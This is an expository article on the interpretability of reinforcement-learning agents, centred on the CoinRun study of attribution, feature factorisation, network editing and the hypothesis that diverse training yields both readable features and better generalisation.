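# Interpretability of reinforcement learning agents and its relation to generalisation

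## Agents, varied training and the measurement of generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Most such agents are neural networks, and no one writes the rules they learn to follow. Interpretability research tries to recover some of those rules by examining the activity inside the network. Generalisation is how well the agent performs in situations that its training did not contain.

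In *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of one video game, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features people can interpret tend to arise if and only if the training environments are diverse enough. This linked interpretability to generalisation. If it is right, varied training produces agents that cope better with new situations and are easier to inspect, and inspecting an agent might give some warning of how it will generalise. Testing the idea requires a measure of generalisation and a definition of "interpretable", and neither is simple.

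### How an agent learns

An agent's policy maps what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. Its value function estimates the future reward the agent will collect from its present situation. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

An agent moves along a corridor with a pit at the left end, a coin worth 1 at the right end, and two squares, A and B, between them. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Partway through training, the value function gives 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and the policy at A chooses left and right with equal probability. The agent steps right from A to B and receives no reward. The estimated return from this step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which exceeds the estimate for A by 0.22. Because this error is positive, training raises the estimate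 for A towards 0.72 and makes "right" more probable there. If the agent had stepped left into the pit, the episode would have ended with no reward and an error of −0.5, and training would have lowered both the estimate for A and the probability of "left".

This scheme is called actor-critic training. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the value function, which makes it possible to judge a step long before any reward arrives. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), used in most of the game experiments described here, is an actor-critic method that also limits how much one update can change the policy.

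In a game the agent receives an image instead of a label like "A", and a convolutional network translates the image into features. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, and pooling steps between layers merge neighbouring positions, so later filters cover more of the screen.

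Hilton and colleagues trained a small network that takes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters, each 7 pixels square, and the next four have 32 filters each. Two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units follow. The network outputs one number for the value and nine that set the probabilities of nine actions, so the policy and value function share nearly all of their layers. At each position, a layer with 32 filters produces 32 activations. A feature is a direction in that 32-dimensional space, meaning a weighted combination of the activations that responds to some property of the input, such as the presence of a coin.

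### CoinRun and Procgen

CoinRun is a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built to measure generalisation in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The level also contains chasms, stationary buzzsaws and enemies that walk back and forth, and touching any of these hazards is fatal. An episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value function amounts to a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 200 steps has a value of about 0.82 of its full reward.

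A randomised program generates each level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The program first picks one of three difficulty settings, which influences how many sections the level has, how large they are and how often obstacles appear. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, so a researcher can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on others that it has almost certainly never seen.

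Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In Maze a mouse looks for cheese; in Heist the player collects coloured keys to open locks that guard a gem; in Miner the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders. All 16 games use the same 15 actions and image size. The original CoinRun paints the character's speed into a corner of the image. The Procgen version leaves it out, which makes the game considerably harder and affects comparisons between results from the two versions.

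For generalisation tests, the Procgen paper recommends training on 500 levels in hard mode or 200 in easy mode, and testing on the full range of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy-mode protocol, with the first 200 levels of each game for training and a stream of later levels for testing.

### The generalisation gap and the number of levels

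The usual measure is the generalisation gap. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the gap for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels}),$$

where $R$ is the total reward the policy can expect in an episode, averaged over the levels in the set. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels.

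In the 2018 CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that played a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and they ran the whole experiment five times. They used two networks: Nature-CNN, which has three convolutional layers, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. With 500 training levels, the IMPALA-CNN agents completed 99.16% of the training levels and 80.25% of new ones, a gap of 18.91 percentage points.

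| Training levels | Nature-CNN train | Nature-CNN test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN train | IMPALA-CNN test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
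| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

The size of the numbers was surprising at the time. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, gives an average episode length of about 100 steps. An agent trained on 100 levels therefore plays each one about 25,000 times, which is ample opportunity to memorise them, and it still fails a third of new levels. In the table, the Nature-CNN agents trained on 16,000 levels have a smaller gap than the IMPALA agents trained on 2,000 (1.66 against 6.90) but complete fewer new levels (87.58% against 90.92%), so ranking the agents by gap alone would put the weaker ones first.

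The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the game. In RandomMazes, a maze game from the same paper, a gap of nearly 12 points remained at 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000. Across the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. In many of the games, the training score improved once the set grew past a certain size, the reverse of what usually happens in supervised learning. They attribute this to the easy levels in a large set, which serve as a curriculum for the hard ones.

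They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as older Atari benchmarks did. The agents got through the first several levels competently, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that transferred.

The pattern also holds in multiplayer games. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on 1 to 10,000 levels of four such games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. The generalisation gap approached zero at around 1,000 levels. They caution that the number of levels is only a proxy for diversity, because levels may differ in ways that are irrelevant to the agent. This caution applies to all of these experiments.

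### Why a gap needs a baseline

A policy that acts at random does equally badly on training and test levels, so its generalisation gap is about zero. Kirk and colleagues point this out, and the Procgen paper had already noted that some of its small gaps only reflected poor play on both sets of levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how much this matters in practice. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and tested them on 100 held-out levels. To set a floor for the scores, he ran a uniformly random policy on the same levels with the same evaluation code.

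In CoinRun, where the coin pays 10, the agents averaged 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on held-out ones after 8 million steps. The gap of 0.02 is weak evidence of generalisation because the agents had not learned much. They did beat the floor of 3.28 on the held-out levels, but Cobbe and colleagues had earlier trained a policy with the screen blanked out and put the trivially achievable score in CoinRun at 5, so most of the 5.72 can be achieved without seeing the screen.

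Heist went wrong in the other direction. After 25 million steps the agents averaged 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels, a gap of 3.94. The floor on the held-out levels was 3.15. Everything the agents had learned stayed on the levels they had trained on. At 8 million steps the gap had been only 1.54, with a held-out score of 2.88, so the larger gap came from better play on familiar levels and from no change on new ones. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so length of training may not be the only cause.)

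Keshari found that test scores can also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. A policy outputs probabilities, and an evaluator can either sample from them or always take the most probable action. In Miner, the policy scored 5.93 on held-out levels when its actions were sampled, against a chance level of 1.17. The same network scored 0.60, well below chance, when it always took the most probable action. Keshari also audited twelve published Procgen codebases, eleven of which test on held-out levels. All eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents, and nine do so without any explicit setting at the point of evaluation.

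Keshari describes his agents as weak, and he tested one algorithm on half of the suite. The IMPALA agents of 2018 solved 98% of new levels, which is clearly better than random play. The gap between training and test performance can mislead when training budgets are small, when checkpoints are early, or when a study compares many agents of uneven skill. Studies that compare interpretability with generalisation often include such a mix of agents. If they use the gap alone, an agent that never learned to play counts as one that generalises well. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, and the score from random play is easy to report alongside both.

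### New levels and new kinds of level

All the tests so far draw training and test levels from the same generator. An out-of-distribution test changes something that the generator never varied. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was put elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. An agent can fail in this way despite a near-zero gap on ordinary unseen levels, because those levels all have the coin in its usual place.

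More levels would not have helped, because even a hundred thousand levels with the coin on the right contain no variety in coin position. Varying the coin's position did help in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. Environment diversity can therefore mean either the number of levels or the range of properties that vary among them, and increasing the first does not necessarily increase the second.

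Procgen makes it hard to study the range of properties because researchers choose the seeds but can't directly control what each seed changes. Kirk and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for this reason and recommend combining random generation with factors that researchers can set. If researchers can control friction and lighting, for example, they can test values inside the training range (interpolation), values outside it (extrapolation), or new combinations of values seen in training.

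Scores on out-of-distribution tests also need a baseline. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score is therefore little evidence of partial success, since the coin often lies on the agent's route.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A feature may be interpretable in the sense that a person can name it. For example, someone might look at the parts of images that activate a feature most strongly, see coins, and label it "coin". Hilton and colleagues scored features in roughly this way, by how consistently each one responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. They describe the process as subjective and noisy.

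A property may also be decodable from the network's activations. To test this, the researcher picks a property in advance, such as whether a coin is in view, and trains a simple linear model, called a linear probe, to predict it from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. The probe may also be detecting something else that accompanies the property. In CoinRun the coin always sits next to a wall at the end of the level, so a probe for coins could score perfectly on ordinary levels by detecting the wall. A person who labels features by eye can make the same mistake.

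The most demanding sense is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language systems, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. It adds that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it, which means comparing the explanation's predictions with what the model does under intervention. There is no agreed test of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

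Checking what a feature does is comparatively easy in game agents. If an agent uses a feature to detect buzzsaws, removing that feature from the network should cause more deaths by buzzsaw and leave the number of deaths from other causes roughly unchanged. Because a seed always reproduces the same level, the experimenter can run the original and altered agents on identical levels and compare the number of deaths from each cause.

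## Reading the hidden layers of a CoinRun agent

Researchers have to find a buzzsaw feature before they can remove it from a network. Hilton and colleagues pick one hidden layer of a trained agent, divide the value function's output among that layer's activations, group the results into a handful of features, and name each feature by looking at examples. They then show the features as a few coloured, labelled spots on the game screen. Each step involves a choice that affects what the final picture means.

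### The network and the layer

The agent trained for about 2 billion time steps on a constant supply of new levels, and by the end it failed fewer than 1% of levels. It has no memory, so it chooses each action from a single frame. This is workable because the corner of the image displays its speed.

Hilton and colleagues designed the network with inspection in mind. They started from the IMPALA design, removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers, switched to a smoother form of pooling, and used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. The last change seemed to make the most difference. With 12 layers, the features that identify objects were spread over several layers and mixed with others that made less sense. With 5, they collected in the third convolutional layer, which is the one Hilton and colleagues analysed. (Agents trained on only 100 levels had far fewer readable features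 there.)

This layer has 32 channels, one for each filter, and each channel is a map of about 32 by 32 positions. A single frame therefore produces about 33,000 activations, too many to inspect one at a time.

### Dividing the value among hidden activations

Let $x$ be a frame, $A(x)$ the activations of the chosen layer, and $F$ the part of the network between that layer and the value output, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Attribution divides the value among the activations. The simplest method multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the value changes with that activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses this method and presents the interface for image classifiers that Hilton and colleagues adapted.

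The gradient only measures how the output responds to small changes in the current activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

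Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. They applied it to inputs such as pixels. Hilton and colleagues applied it to the hidden layer, taking a straight path from a layer with every activation at zero to the layer's real activations:

$$\text{attribution}_i(x) = A_i(x)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

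Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th activation, and $\alpha$ scales the whole layer up from nothing to full strength.

The attributions add up to a known total. Define $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha A(x))$, the value when the layer is at strength $\alpha$. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i A_i(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(\alpha A(x)\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions on the right and $g(1) - g(0)$ on the left, so

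$$\sum_i \text{attribution}_i(x) = F(A(x)) - F(0) = V(x) - F(0).$$

$F(0)$ is the value output when every activation in this layer is zero, not the value of a black screen. In this agent, $F(0)$ was of the same order of magnitude as the average value, so Hilton and colleagues interpreted positive attribution as "good news" about reaching the coin and negative attribution as "bad news".

Suppose the layer had just two activations, $c$ for a coin and $s$ for a buzzsaw, and the rest of the network computed

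$$F(c, s) = 0.7 + 0.1c - 0.05cs.$$

The last term makes a coin worth less when a buzzsaw is also present. With $c = 2$ and $s = 1$ the value is 0.8, and the baseline is 0.7, which leaves 0.1 to divide. Along the straight path $c = 2\alpha$ and $s = \alpha$, so

$$\text{coin: } 2\int_0^1 (0.1 - 0.05\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.15, \qquad \text{buzzsaw: } 1\int_0^1 (-0.05 \times 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = -0.05.$$

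These add up to 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would give 0.1 for the coin and −0.1 for the buzzsaw, a total of zero, even though the value is above its baseline. Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$. In this example, that would give 0.145 and −0.055, a total of 0.09 instead of 0.1.

Different paths can divide the same total of 0.1 differently. If the path first raised the coin activation to 2 and then the buzzsaw activation to 1, the attributions would be 0.2 for the coin and −0.1 for the buzzsaw. In the opposite order, they would be 0.1 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition, and they concede that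 preferring one result over another can be "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, likewise notes that the proofs favouring integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

For a hidden layer, the path can run through input space or activation space. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) follows a path from a baseline image to the real one and credits each hidden neuron with the part of the change in output that flows through it. Hilton and colleagues use a path through activation space, which requires only the part of the network above that layer, but the intermediate activations along it may not correspond to any image.

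### Grouping the attributions

Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce thousands of attributions to a few features. This method approximates each row of a table of numbers by adding together a few patterns in varying amounts, with no negative patterns or amounts. For example, the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are enough to rebuild a table with the rows (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 6). The second row is twice the first pattern, and the last row is the first pattern plus twice the second. Real data fits only approximately, so the algorithm searches for patterns that keep the error small.

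Because the method allows no negative numbers, its patterns can't cancel each other out, and they tend to correspond to parts. On photographs of faces, it finds parts such as mouths and noses. Principal component analysis, a common alternative that allows negative numbers, finds distorted whole faces that have to be added and subtracted to make a real one.

In the CoinRun analysis, each row of the table is one position in one frame, and each column is one of the 32 channels. The few thousand frames were sampled from the agent's play. The pattern does not include position, so a coin produces the same feature wherever it appears. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computed a new set of groups for every image, whereas the CoinRun analysis uses a single set for all frames, which lets a viewer follow one feature through a whole episode.

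The table can hold either activations or attributions. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, factorising activations describes what the network detected, while factorising attributions describes what caused its present behaviour. When Hilton and colleagues reduced the activations to 16 features, they found coins and buzzsaws, but also the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes and the edges of the screen. When they reduced the attributions to four features, they found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a feature for either the agent or an enemy moving right. They concluded that attributions usually pick out more important features when there are few features, because attribution gives little weight to a strong response that hardly affects the value.

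Attributions can be negative, but the factorisation doesn't allow negative values, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. The attributions (0.15, −0.05) from the example above become the rows (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.05). This lets the same feature have a positive attribution in one place and a negative one in another.

The resulting features were close to single channels, so in this network the factorisation mostly selected the channels that matter. This may not hold in other networks, and later methods use factorisation differently. *CRAFT* (2023) factorises the activations of an image classifier first, then measures how much each resulting concept influences the predictions. For language models, *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) uses a looser version that allows negative numbers in the patterns but not in the amounts.

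### Naming the features

At this stage, a feature is only a list of 32 numbers. To name it, Hilton and colleagues found the frames and positions where it responded most strongly and cut out the patch of screen at each one. They limited how many of these patches, called dataset examples, could come from the same position, to keep the set varied. Then they looked at the patches and wrote a label for the feature.

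They had first tried to generate images by starting from random noise and using gradients to change the pixels step by step so that a chosen neuron responded more strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that an optimised image can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Without constraints, however, the optimisation produces noise to which the network responds strongly, so researchers add constraints such as shifting the image slightly between steps. Dataset examples are the strictest constraint, because they only allow images that really occurred, but they bring back the risk of mistaking something that appears alongside the cause for the cause itself.

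Image generation gave detailed pictures for a classifier trained on photographs, but featureless clouds of colour for every layer of the CoinRun agent after the first. Hilton and colleagues tried changing both the method and the agent's training, but nothing produced readable pictures. They tried larger and smaller shifts, and targets other than single neurons, including the directions found by factorisation. Because the images tended towards extreme colours in the middle, they also added a penalty, but it only shrank the affected area. They retrained the agent on more varied visuals, with randomly generated characters and objects and with noise added to the screen, and briefly tried training it on images altered to fool it.

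Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had run into the same problem with Atari games and concluded that the agents' features were not complex enough to reconstruct a meaningful frame. Hilton and colleagues offer a similar explanation: CoinRun requires little visual ability, and an agent can recognise objects from small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on real game frames but behave unpredictably on the arbitrary images the optimiser explores.

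Rupprecht and colleagues got better pictures by training a second network to generate game frames and searching only among the frames it could produce. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they looked for frames in which the agent rated a particular action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed the oxygen nearly gone, when the only sensible move is to surface. When they watched the agent play, it died mostly from running out of oxygen. The drawback is that the pictures also depend on the second network.

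Clear pictures might not have been trustworthy either. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how the image classifier Inception-V1 processes photographs and optimised images of the same class. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for the photographs and the optimised images differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They also found channels in standard networks that respond to no training image, but whose optimised images look no different from those of working channels.

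### Failures and hallucinations

The interface plays back an episode with coloured circles over the game screen. Each colour stands for a feature, and a larger circle means a stronger attribution. Good news and bad news appear on separate copies of the frame, alongside the network's outputs and the action it took.

Hilton and colleagues used it to examine some levels the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far right in mid-air to avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where the agent was about to land moved out of view below the screen, and the agent didn't travel far enough to reach it. The agent has no memory, so anything out of sight has no effect on its next action, which contributed to the first and third failures.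 Unlucky sampling from the policy often contributed as well. These cases were hand-picked, so they illustrate how the agent can fail but not how common each cause is.

They also searched for moments when play went much better or worse than the value function had predicted, using a many-step version of the error that drives actor-critic training. They found two cases, which they call hallucinations, where the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In the first, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one time step when the coin feature responded to a curved, yellow-brown background shape that happened to be next to a wall. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step when the buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. There was also a real buzzsaw in the frame, but most of the attribution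 was on the character.

Both episodes were too brief to change what the agent did. They show that the value estimate can jump while behaviour stays the same, so explaining the value function does not necessarily explain the policy.

### Editing the network

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues changed the network's weights so that it could no longer use a chosen feature. If $v$ is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, written as a column of numbers, the matrix

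$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of an activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. ($I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) They built this projection into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so it applies at every position on the screen. Because each direction was close to a single channel, the edit nearly amounts to deleting that channel's outgoing weights.

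They made one edited agent without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
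| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature multiplied buzzsaw failures by about 34 and left failures from left-moving enemies unchanged at 0.16%. Removing the enemy feature multiplied enemy failures by about 29 and left buzzsaw failures almost unchanged. Each edit is a control for the other, because if damaging any channel in this layer made the agent play worse overall, both kinds of failure would have risen each time.

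This is much stronger evidence than the coloured circles. The features came from attributions to the value function, but the policy selects the actions that lead to an agent's death. The policy and value function share this layer, so the edit removed the feature from both, and the extra deaths show that the policy relied on it.

The second edit was less selective than the first. Failures caused by right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97% (about 12 levels to 97). Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can change direction, so an enemy the agent missed while it was moving left might turn round and kill the agent. The feature might also help to detect enemies moving right. The failure counts are consistent with both explanations.

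Neither edit made the agent completely blind to its target. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, which gives an idea of how often a fully blind agent would hit them and fail. The buzzsaw edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisibility caused. By repeating the procedure, Hilton and colleagues raised this to roughly 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. They infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their interface did not identify.

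A label such as "buzzsaw feature" is therefore accurate but incomplete. When the feature responds to a buzzsaw, there is good reason to think the response matters. But anyone using the interface to check whether an agent has detected a hazard would have to allow for the possibility that the network detected it in another way, even if the feature did not respond.

### Errors in reading the features

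Attributions sometimes have the wrong sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens because some things tend to appear together. Suppose the end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks give the same result on ordinary levels, but in the second the wall has negative attribution. That attribution would accurately describe the network's arithmetic, but a person would be wrong to conclude from it that walls are dangerous.

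The attributions were also concentrated in very few places. In the same frame, the ten largest combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues blurred the attributions over neighbouring positions so that the size of each circle would reflect the strength of the attribution, though this made the response's exact position somewhat less clear.

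Attributions are harder to interpret in unusual frames. When the network produces extreme values, most features can show large positive and negative attributions at once, and part of the total may not belong to any named feature. The interface displays this remainder separately. One possible reason is that the factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual ones barely affect which features it finds. The false buzzsaw appeared in one of these frames, so its diagnosis is less certain than it may seem. A more direct check would be to change the character's colour in that frame and see whether the value recovers.

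This is a problem for anyone using the interface to investigate failures. A well-trained agent rarely fails, and the frames that lead to failure are more likely to be unusual than those on which the method works best.

The labels can be misleading because they are based on the examples with the strongest responses. In the version based on activations, every example patch for one feature contained a buzzsaw, and Hilton and colleagues labelled the feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". During play, however, it often responds to platforms without buzzsaws. This could happen if the feature gives a lot of weight to platforms and a little to buzzsaws, since a platform with a buzzsaw would then produce the strongest response. Looking at moderate responses as well would reveal whether the feature also responds to platforms alone.

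A feature can also mean different things in different parts of the screen. Hilton and colleagues checked for this by finding the strongest example separately at each position. The coin feature also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when it showed the character running right at full speed, so the label "coin" is wrong there. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the network can use one channel for both without ambiguity.

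## The diversity hypothesis and the experiment on the number of training levels

Hilton and colleagues noticed that the interpretable features in their agent described objects, and that CoinRun's generator randomises the arrangement of objects. They also couldn't identify any interpretable features unless the agent had trained on many game levels. These two observations led to the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at any given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. A level of abstraction is the kind of thing a feature describes, such as colours, objects or the rules of the game.

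### The two halves of the hypothesis

The "only if" half of the hypothesis means that diversity is necessary for readable features, so an agent trained too narrowly should have none. Clear coin and buzzsaw features in an agent trained on 100 levels would be evidence against this half. The "if" half means that diversity is also sufficient, so any agent with varied enough training should have readable features. If an agent trained on 100,000 levels had none, that would be evidence against the "if" half.

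Hilton and colleagues argue for the "only if" half as follows. They expect a feature to be interpretable only if it is general enough, and they think that narrow training does not favour general features, because memorising works just as well. Suppose that in one of 100 training levels a buzzsaw stands just beyond an oddly shaped hill in the background. An agent that jumps when the hill appears gets as much reward as one that jumps when the buzzsaw appears. With 100,000 levels, the agent would need to memorise a huge number of such landmarks, whereas a single buzzsaw detector would work in all of them.

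Both steps are open to doubt. Someone who knew the training levels could state exactly what the hill detector responds to and why the agent uses it, even though the detector is not general. The second step considers only what training rewards. If memorising and recognising earn the same reward, something else must determine which one the agent learns, and it could favour recognising. For example, a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position on the screen, which might make one buzzsaw detector easier to learn than a hundred landmarks.

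Hilton and colleagues don't expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. If a game randomised the colour of the sky without affecting play, an agent would have no reason to develop a sky feature. They still expect diversity to produce interpretable features very often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

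Diversity may well push a network towards features that work on new levels, but the hypothesis also requires that people can understand those features. A network could combine edges, colours and speeds into a signal that predicts danger on every level but corresponds to nothing a person would name. The "if" half of the hypothesis, that diverse training tends to produce interpretable features, depends on signals like this being uncommon.

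### Fourteen agents and two raters

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on a fixed set of 100 levels and built the same interface for it, but could make little sense of the result. The value estimate rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many time steps were left. The features behind the estimate mostly detected background objects, which have no effect on play.

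To measure the effect, they trained two agents on each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. They tested every agent on 10,000 levels drawn from its training set and 10,000 drawn from the full range of the generator. The interface identified eight features in each agent. Two researchers independently scored them for consistency and for whether their effect on the value function made sense, without being shown the number of training levels.

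The table gives the average test success of the two agents, the four interpretability scores, and the average of those scores. All figures are percentages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Agent 1, rater 1 | Agent 1, rater 2 | Agent 2, rater 1 | Agent 2, rater 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 52.5 | 8.75 | 15 | 3.75 | 20.0 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 22.5 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 12.8 |
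| 1,000 | 74.2 | 11.25 | 10 | 15 | 21.25 | 14.4 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 45 | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 90 | 56.25 | 53.75 | 72.5 | 68.1 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 83.75 | 84.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 91.25 | 70 | 96.25 | 77.5 | 83.8 |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. The generalisation gap therefore falls from 37 percentage points to 0.2 almost entirely because test success rises. None of the small gaps is due to poor performance on the training levels.

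Hilton and colleagues describe the scores as the percentage of features that were interpretable, but they can't be simple counts. With eight features, a count would give a multiple of 12.5%, and most of these scores are multiples of 1.25% but not of 12.5%. The raters may have marked each feature in tenths, or judged it several times. A score of 20% could therefore mean that one or two features were clear or that all eight were slightly clear.

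### Where the improvement happens

Across the seven training-set sizes, average test success and average interpretability correlate at about 0.91, but they don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, test success rises by 11 points while interpretability doesn't improve. Between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, interpretability rises from 14% to 68%. It increases again by 30,000 levels and then stops rising.

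The flat part at the start matters for the hypothesis because it shows that an agent can generalise to some extent without readable features, or at least without any that this method finds. Agents trained on 1,000 levels completed 74% of new levels, although the raters could hardly interpret their features. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because CoinRun is a forgiving game. In its Procgen version, a policy that cannot see the screen gets about half of the available reward, so some of the 74% probably comes from running right and jumping often.

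Whether interpretability lags behind generalisation depends on how one measures success. It seems to lag when measured against the success rate on test levels, which had made about three quarters of its total rise by 3,000 levels, while interpretability was still at 35%. But the average failure rates on new levels are 37.0%, 32.7%, 25.8%, 9.9%, 2.5%, 1.2% and 0.7%. The steepest proportional drop, by a factor of nearly four, is between 3,000 and 10,000 levels, where interpretability also rises most. On this scale the two improve at about the same time, so there is no clear lag.

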